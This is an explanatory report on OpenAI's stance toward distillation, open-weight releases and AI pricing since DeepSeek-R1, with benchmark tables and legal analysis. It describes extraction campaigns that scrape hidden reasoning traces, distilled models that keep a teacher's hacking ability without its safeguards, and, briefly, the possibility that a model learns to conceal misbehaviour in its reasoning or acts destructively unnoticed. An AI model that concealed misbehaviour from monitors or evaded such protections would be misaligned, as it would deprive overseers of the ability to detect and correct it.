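# OpenAI on distillation, open weights and falling AI costs since January 2025

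## Background: the three ideas and OpenAI's position before 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has sold access to its leading language models since 2020 without letting anyone download them. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1, a model that in mathematics matched the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold, and came close to it in competitive programming. DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price and let anyone download the model. The release drew wide attention to three subjects: distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another; open weights, or publishing a model's trained parameters; and how quickly a given level of AI performance gets cheaper. All three affect how long a company can stay ahead after paying to develop something new.

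### How distillation works

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In distillation, that text comes from another model, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts and collects its answers, along with its reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working through a problem) if the teacher shows them. The developer then discards wrong or unreadable answers and trains a second model, the student, on the rest. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of the word-pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next word-piece. A lower value means the student is more likely to reproduce the teacher's answer.

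The developer needs only the text the teacher produces, not its weights, so a paying customer of a closed model can in principle distil it. Companies routinely distil their own models to fit them onto phones and other small devices (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

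The main alternative for teaching a model to reason is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that describes R1 (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports using a version that samples 16 answers to each question and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. A weak model facing hard problems therefore spends much of its computing time on failed attempts. Distillation gives it complete worked solutions, including some it would rarely find by itself.

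For a direct comparison in the same paper, DeepSeek assembled 804,745 samples, averaging about 5,400 word-pieces each. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and code. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones. The remaining 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and drew on the data and methods behind an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. DeepSeek trained six existing models on this set, with two or three passes through it. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and came from two downloadable families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on them.

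As a control, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The scores below are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. AIME is an American high-school mathematics contest, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. GPT-4o was an OpenAI model that answered without a long reasoning phase.

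| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled model closed 78% of the gap between the control and R1 on AIME, but only 43% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. This suggests that distillation transfers problem-solving methods to a small model more easily than knowledge. The pattern was stronger in the smallest student model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 28.9 on AIME, three times GPT-4o's result, but only 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, well below GPT-4o.

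Distillation saved computing during the student's training. At 512 answers per step, the control had to generate more than five million answers of its own, each up to 32,768 word-pieces long, and still finished far behind a student that generated none during training. Training the teacher also costs money. In a later revision of the paper, DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, including $10,000 for preparing training samples. A company that distils another company's model avoids most of that cost and the far larger cost of the base model.

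DeepSeek, which made the students, ran only one control. That is weak evidence for a general rule, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek also expected that adding reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the students substantially, so the score of 72.6 is not an upper limit. Still, none of the six students matched R1 on AIME in a single attempt, and Guo and colleagues concluded that going beyond existing limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Their evidence suggests that distillation is a cheap way to get close to the performance of a model that someone else has already built.

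### Open weights, open source and API access

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own machines. The developer may keep the training data and code private. Users can retrain the model for their own purposes and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on technology policy. In an inquiry into open-weight models, NTIA (2024) expected them to bring AI tools to small companies and researchers and perhaps to speed up safety research, but also to make harm from advanced models more likely and larger in scale.

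In the strict sense, "open source" requires more than published weights. The release must also include the code and detailed information about the training data, so that others can study and rebuild the system, and the licence must permit any use. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, disagrees because Meta restricts commercial use (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). Many people still use "open source" and "open weights" interchangeably. DeepSeek described R1 as "fully open-source", although it published the weights and a technical report but did not release the training data.

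With an API (application programming interface), the model stays on its developer's computers. Customers send and receive text over the internet and pay according to the amount. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, change the model and set the price. It can also hide part of the output. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning trace from users. Nolan points out that the step-by-step answers might still have been enough to help train a rival model.

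### Tokens, prices and the cost of a result

Developers measure and price text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. An API usually has one price per million input tokens and a higher price per million output tokens, which include any reasoning trace.

The cost of a solved problem depends on how many tokens a model writes as well as on the price per token. On a set of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. At the same price per token, a correct answer from R1 would have cost about five times as much as one from GPT-4o.

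That comparison, however, is between models of different ability. Cost at fixed capability is the cost of using the cheapest model that reaches a required level, say 60% on this set of problems. GPT-4o does not reach that level. Letting it answer each problem 16 times and taking the most common answer barely raised its score, though it used more tokens in total than R1. A model with a higher price per token or a longer trace can therefore be the cheapest way to get a result, and the cost of a fixed capability can fall steeply while the newest models stay expensive.

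### OpenAI's record on openness, 2015 to 2024

OpenAI began as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from donors who included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. It did not promise to publish every model. Musk recalled a stronger commitment in 2023. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as writing that he had chosen the name because the company was to be open source.

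The first well-known exception came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and would release a much smaller version. The company admitted that others could reproduce the work and called the decision an experiment. It then published larger versions in stages, including one of 345 million parameters in May, and released the full weights that November. By then other groups had released bigger models. Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers judged the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next-largest version (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that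 extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI changed course with GPT-3 in 2020, offering the model only through an API, which was the company's first commercial product. That September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed the technology to Microsoft. Its reasons for choosing an API included revenue to help pay for research and the ability to withdraw access from people who misused the model, which is impossible once the weights are public. OpenAI kept the weights of its flagship language models private but went on releasing those of some other systems, including CLIP, which links images to text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

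When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld even the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview for the technology site The Verge, asked Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder, why the company had moved away from sharing its work. Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, open-sourcing it made no sense, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. For GPT-4, however, he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", and he told Fortune (2023) much the same. He also conceded that outside study of open models would help people develop safeguards.

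A year later the company took a softer public position. In its March 2024 response to the NTIA's inquiry, OpenAI (2024) called open weights and APIs "tools for achieving beneficial AI" and said the best American AI ecosystem would include both. It credited open weights with helping academic research and letting people run and adapt models on their own devices. In defence of APIs, it described how it had worked with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have kept running the models on their own hardware.

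In the comment, OpenAI also said that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should test for catastrophic risks before any release, open or closed. For open weights, the tests should include attempts to retrain the model for harmful ends, since a hostile user would try the same. OpenAI asked for no such tests on much cheaper models. It added that even its most capable models at the time did not rate as especially risky, which fits Sutskever's admission that competition was the stronger reason for secrecy. It also predicted that the frontier capabilities of the time "will eventually proliferate widely". OpenAI had not then released the weights of a new language model for more than four years.

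### The release of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*. On 20 January 2025 it published the weights of R1, along with a technical report and the six distilled models. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) put R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification, and expressly allowed customers to train other models on its API's outputs.

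DeepSeek's API charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat, or about 27 times as much. The gap in cost per solved problem would differ if one model wrote longer traces, but both reasoned at length before answering. Distillation also became cheap. Generating some 4.3 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to train its own distilled models, would have cost about $9,400 at R1's output price, not counting rejected answers.

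DeepSeek's claim that R1 performed as well as OpenAI's o1 held for some tasks but not others. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2 for o1, and 2,029 compared with 2,061 in ratings based on Codeforces programming contests. It trailed o1 by four points on GPQA Diamond and scored 30.1 to o1's 47.0 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the o1 API from mainland China.

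Investors reacted to the apparent cost of building the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated from DeepSeek's figures that the main training run of R1's base model took 2.66 million GPU hours, or about $5.3 million at $2 an hour. It judged the figures to be, if anything, high for a model of that design. The $5.3 million covers only computing time for that run, not salaries, earlier experiments or hardware purchases. Even so, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 14% in early trading as the news spread, according to *DeepSeek Releases an OpenAI-Comparable Large Language Model*.

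OpenAI faced more than a cheaper competitor, because any company with enough hardware could now host a model close to o1 and charge for it, or build on it without paying OpenAI. Altman admitted before the end of the month that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, as Fortune (2025) later reported. By then OpenAI was also complaining that Chinese companies were constantly trying to distil the leading American models.

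## The accusations that Chinese companies trained on OpenAI's outputs

OpenAI made its first public accusation at the end of January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. It told reporters that it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models, and that it would share more as it learned more. It did not name the models, estimate the number of requests or explain how it had connected them to DeepSeek.

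David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, made a stronger claim when he told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* later cited his remark as an early instance of the same complaint. Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had "some evidence". Nobody published the logs, account records or copied text that would have let outsiders check these claims.

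The public evidence was circumstantial. TechCrunch had reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers might do that, but so might one trained on ordinary web pages, because by then people had posted a lot of ChatGPT's writing online.

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper with the referees' comments and the company's answers. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned to reason by copying examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers from those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not intentionally added synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of that training. One referee,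 Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature that he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked without OpenAI's examples.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm the denial because the company has kept its training data private. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning traces, so an ordinary customer could have collected only its answers and summaries of its reasoning. The public record supports DeepSeek's admission that it was indirectly exposed to OpenAI's outputs, but does not settle whether DeepSeek also collected them on purpose.

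### What OpenAI's terms forbid and allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for consumers, in force since 1 January 2026, forbid users to extract output automatically or to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The terms also give users ownership of the output and assign them whatever rights OpenAI has in it, "if any". A customer can therefore own a piece of text and still break the contract by training a competing model on it.

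Businesses sign a different agreement. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI barred them from using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI’s products and services", with two exceptions. They could use output to train models that mainly sort or classify data, if they did not distribute or sell those models, and to customise OpenAI's own models through its paid services. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older contract, contain the same ban and exceptions. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer business agreement effective 1 January 2026.

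The second exception covers a product that OpenAI has offered since October 2024. A customer stores the answers of a large OpenAI model and uses them to train a smaller one. The smaller model stays on OpenAI's computers, and the customer pays to use it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, counts such tools among the legitimate uses of distillation. OpenAI's objection has therefore always depended on who distils its models and for what purpose.

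OpenAI spelled out the ban in more detail when it revised its usage policies on 20 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* that customers building a substitute for OpenAI's models may not use those models to write training data or tasks, to grade or rank answers, or to select data. The ban applies even to someone who does this work for another party and never trains a model, a case that the short consumer clause does not mention. Companies that resell direct access to the models now need OpenAI's approval.

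### Whether OpenAI could enforce them

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that a court would uphold such a ban. American copyright law protects works with a human author, so it largely doesn't cover a model's output, and a company that owns no right in a text has little to license. The company can still sue for breach of contract under state law, but federal copyright law can override a contract claim that is effectively a copyright claim, and anti-hacking laws offer only limited help. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. They also observed that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although people broke them constantly.

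OpenAI's contracts support part of this argument, since the company assigns to the customer any rights it has in the output and adds that it may have none. The May 2025 business agreement does let OpenAI claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the restrictions, and it lifts the overall cap on damages for wilful misconduct. But those provisions bind only the customer who agreed to them. OpenAI would have to show that a Chinese laboratory was behind an account, perhaps one opened in another name, and then collect damages from a company in China.

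In Tokyo on 3 February 2025, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "no plans" to sue DeepSeek "right now" and would continue building good products instead. OpenAI can still use its terms to close accounts without going to court. By November 2026 it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞.

Critics also accused OpenAI of inconsistency, because it had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* added the aside "yes, you read that right" when it reported a later round of complaints about data theft. OpenAI holds that training on publicly available internet material is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. It set out this position in January 2024, after The New York Times sued it.

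That reply does not fully answer the charge. OpenAI can say that its customers accept a contract and that a distilled rival competes directly with the model it learned from. But news publishers make a similar complaint about ChatGPT, which can answer questions that would otherwise have brought readers to their sites. On copyright alone, a company that distils OpenAI's models may be in a stronger position than OpenAI, because newspaper articles have human authors, while a language model's output mostly does not count as anyone's work. OpenAI's legal complaint therefore depends mainly on its contract claim, which Henderson and Lemley consider weak.

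### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek again on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its work and that of other leading American laboratories. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees and accused the company of "obfuscated methods". According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that these employees had written code to access American models. This charge was much more specific than the one of January 2025 because it described what particular people had done. OpenAI also extended the complaint to other Chinese AI companies and university laboratories.

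Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made a similar accusation on 23 February. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes just over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, while Just Security attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic also named the kinds of evidence it used, including matching internet addresses, request data and reports from other companies. That makes its accusation easier to assess than OpenAI's, although outsiders still have to trust its reading of the records.

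On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had named, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They made the accusation in a joint advisory, which China's commerce ministry rejected the next day. According to eSecurity Planet, the ministry said that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique.

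Three weeks later OpenAI accused a second company, Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI called this "consistent with adversarial distillation", its term for the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, an article for the security news site CyberScoop, that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot,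 but said it did not know whether all of the activity was connected.

Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. When CyberScoop asked for more, the company declined "for security reasons". Such secrecy can be justified, since the operators would learn what to change from a list of clues, but readers still have only OpenAI's word about a competitor. The announcement also does not show that Moonshot trained a model on what the operators obtained.

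It is unclear from these numbers how much that could have been. 日本時事新聞 notes that the 16,000 prompts were attempts, not successes. If all of them had worked, those two days would have yielded about 2% as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models. But even a small set of well-chosen examples can be worth collecting. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a training set of 10,750 examples from about 5,000 answers by o1 and used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

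### Distillation as a safety problem

On 20 November OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents distillation chiefly as a danger to the public. OpenAI argues that a student model can pick up a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Attackers as well as defenders can use a model that finds flaws in software, and a model that can assist biologists might also assist someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. A copy trained only on the original model's useful answers may comply with such a request even if the original would refuse it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, had made the same argument in February in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

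OpenAI backed the argument with an experiment, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, then one of OpenAI's strongest, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on records of this work, the first on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that customers can see and the second on the complete traces. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on two security tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, the latter of which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. The table gives their scores in per cent. The token budget is the most output, by a weighted count, that a student could use for reasoning.

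| Test | Stage and token budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After, about 520,000 tokens | 30.6 | 38.4 |

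With the largest budget, the student trained on full traces did better on both tests. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports the same overall result. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of complete traces, even from legitimate tasks, can teach a student skills beyond those tasks, and that protecting the traces therefore limits how much ability the student gains.

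The results suggest that hiding a model's reasoning only partly keeps its abilities from spreading. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries reached 73% of the score of the student trained on full traces on ExploitBench, and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. It scored higher than the other student on ExploitBench when both had to reason briefly. On SEC-bench Pro, light reinforcement learning raised its score from 1.5 to 30.6, a far larger gain than full traces had provided before that stage. A laboratory that can see only summaries but can do some further training could make up much of the difference. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, with one student model, and says it is continuing with other students and training methods.

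Besides safety, OpenAI has a commercial reason to oppose distillation. It listed the theft of intellectual property among its concerns, and a company that sells access to a model gains from making it harder to copy, whatever the copy is used for. The safety risk is still real. According to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking. Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3 because it is an open model. However, Anthropic's warning does not establish that the model's hacking ability came from distillation.

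Hiding the reasoning also harms honest customers, and there are safety arguments against it as well as for it. O'Shei objects that these customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to read them, because a reasoning trace often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Without the trace, a company that lets a model act on its behalf might notice the problem only after the model has done something destructive.

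### How much distillation has helped Chinese developers

Chinese developers themselves have documented the practice best. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), an article carried by AsiaOne. The Shanghai project that used o1's answers is one example. In April 2025 researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 the Shanghai university and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans from which a smaller model learned to coordinate several AI agents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice is appealing because a team short of computing power can pay once for an expensive answer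 and use it many times.

These papers are firmer evidence than any of the accusations because the people who used the models reported it openly. They show that Chinese universities and large companies trained models on OpenAI's outputs, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot built its leading model that way. Most of the projects concerned a particular skill. Reuters concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper system but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

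People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* explains that OpenAI's contribution to a model can be hard to measure, because a developer may use an OpenAI model to create data for a small specialised model, then use that model to process documents for a third.

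Chinese officials have defended distillation in private as well as in public. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, their counterparts called the technique a standard way to develop AI. According to AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not instruct anyone to use American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also distil their own models, so the disagreement is over permission. The Chinese officials' answer leaves open which uses of a paid service they would count as theft.

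OpenAI has asked Congress for help. In the November post, it supported legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign entities that extract capabilities from American models, along with stricter export controls on chips, 日本時事新聞 reports. The two requests are complementary because a student model's abilities depend both on how many of the teacher model's outputs its developer collects and on how much computing power is available for training. Sanctions would spare OpenAI from proving a breach of contract in court, but they would make accurate attribution more important, since a mistake could shut an innocent company out of the American market.

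Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator has argued instead for letting American laboratories that publish open-weight models distil the leading closed models too. Sanctions on foreign companies would not help those laboratories. OpenAI's terms make no exception for American competitors, so an American laboratory that obeys them cannot use training data that a Chinese rival may be collecting anyway.

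## Open weights: from Altman's January 2025 admission to the gpt-oss models

Altman took questions on Reddit on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1. When a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights and publishing research, he replied that the company was discussing it. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to the text posted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025). But he added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that the matter was "not our current highest priority". Fortune's headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), left out those qualifications, which made a personal opinion look more like a change of company policy.

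### From the admission to the release

In February, Altman asked his followers on X which of two open models would be more useful. One would need a graphics chip (GPU) and be about as capable as o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released on the day of the Reddit session. The other would be the best model OpenAI could make for a phone. The o3-mini-level model won with about 54% of the vote.

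OpenAI announced on 31 March that it would release an open-weight language model within months, its first since GPT-2. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said that start-ups and developers wanted to retrain models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

The company then postponed the release twice. In June, Altman said only that it had achieved something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025). In July, he said OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because it could not retract the weights after publishing them, according to Particle.news' summary, *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. On the day of the second delay, Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters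 that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming tests.

OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025.

### How a 117-billion-parameter model fits on one chip

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the parameters sit in many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, every layer has 128 experts and the router chooses four. The model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, about a seventh as many as R1 uses. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token.

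The unused experts save computation, but they still have to be in memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, which would bring gpt-oss-120b to about 234 GB, enough to fill three 80 GB chips. OpenAI instead trained the model to work with its expert parameters stored in a 4-bit format. Each group of 32 numbers also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per number. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the parameter counts needed to work out the total:

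- Experts: 114.71 billion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 = 60.9 GB
- Everything else: 2.12 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 4.2 GB

The sum is about 65 GB, which agrees with the published file size of 60.8 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). That leaves about 15 GB of an 80 GB chip for the text the model is working on. The smaller model runs in 16 GB of memory, so a good laptop can run it. R1 would need about 356 GB even in the same compact format.

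The main training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour, the rate Epoch AI used for DeepSeek's base model, that is about $4.2 million. Altman called the release "the result of billions of dollars of research". His figure is compatible with this estimate for a single run because it covers the research OpenAI did to learn how to train such a model.

### How good the models were

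OpenAI compared the new models mainly with o3-mini and o4-mini, a stronger small model it had been selling since April. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, its new flagship. The table gives OpenAI's own scores for all five models, in per cent, with the gpt-oss models at their highest reasoning setting. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
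|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 86.5 | 92.7 | 94.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 85.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 62.4 | 49.3 | 68.1 | 74.9 |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that the larger model "matches or exceeds" o4-mini in contest programming, general problem solving and the use of software tools. In the model card, OpenAI said only that the model approaches o4-mini, which fits the table better. The larger model was two points behind GPT-5 in mathematics but more than twelve behind in repairing software. OpenAI thus gave away a model that performed nearly as well as the small model it had launched four months earlier.

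The high mathematics scores also depend on long reasoning. gpt-oss-120b solved 92.5% of the AIME 2025 problems at the highest of its three reasoning settings, but 50.4% at the lowest. At the highest setting, the smaller model wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average, so a user saves less by choosing it than they might expect from its size.

Both gpt-oss models were poor at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of questions correctly and 78.2% wrongly, so it rarely declined to answer. The smaller model got 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49.1% of the time, against 36.1% for o4-mini. OpenAI had expected this because smaller models hold less knowledge, and it noted that web searches reduce such errors. R1, which has almost six times as many parameters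 as gpt-oss-120b, had scored 30.1% on SimpleQA in January. Like DeepSeek's distilled models, the gpt-oss models came close to much larger ones in reasoning but not in knowledge.

Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI declined to compare the models' general abilities with those of Chinese open models and left that to outsiders. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own benchmarks, ranked gpt-oss-120b as the most capable American open-weight model, but behind DeepSeek's updated R1 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3. Both use several times as many parameters per token, so gpt-oss-120b was unusually efficient, though not the best open model.

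### What OpenAI published and what it kept

Along with the weights, OpenAI published its tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens), example code for running the models, and a detailed account of their architecture. It did not release the training code or the training data, which it described only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. It also did not release the base models, the versions from before the models were trained to reason and to refuse harmful requests. Researchers often prefer base models because they can study or redo that later training. By the strict definition, gpt-oss is open-weight, not open source, although "oss" normally stands for open-source software.

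Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued before the release that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components so it could offer something useful without revealing how its best models worked. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that Meta and Mistral had also kept proprietary information out of their open releases. He thought this was the best a company could do if it wanted to help developers without harming its main business.

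Users can see the gpt-oss models' complete reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides in its paid models. OpenAI also did not train the gpt-oss models to make their traces look acceptable, because it feared that such training might teach a model to conceal misbehaviour. It hoped researchers would use the traces to study how to monitor a model's reasoning. Anyone can also collect the traces to train another model.

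OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell them, provided that those who redistribute them keep the required notices. The licence does not restrict what users do with the models' output. OpenAI added a usage policy that requires users to obey applicable law and does not mention competing models. A company may therefore use gpt-oss to train a direct competitor to OpenAI, although OpenAI's terms of use forbid doing this with output from its paid models. A developer who rents gpt-oss from a hosting company may still have to follow that company's own terms.

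This is a limited concession to American laboratories that want to distil OpenAI's models legally. They can train their models on complete traces without breaking a contract, but only with a teacher model slightly weaker than o4-mini.

### The safety case for releasing the weights

OpenAI could not recall the weights once it released them, so it first tested what attackers might achieve by retraining them, as it had advised in its 2024 comment to the NTIA. It retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release the resulting versions.

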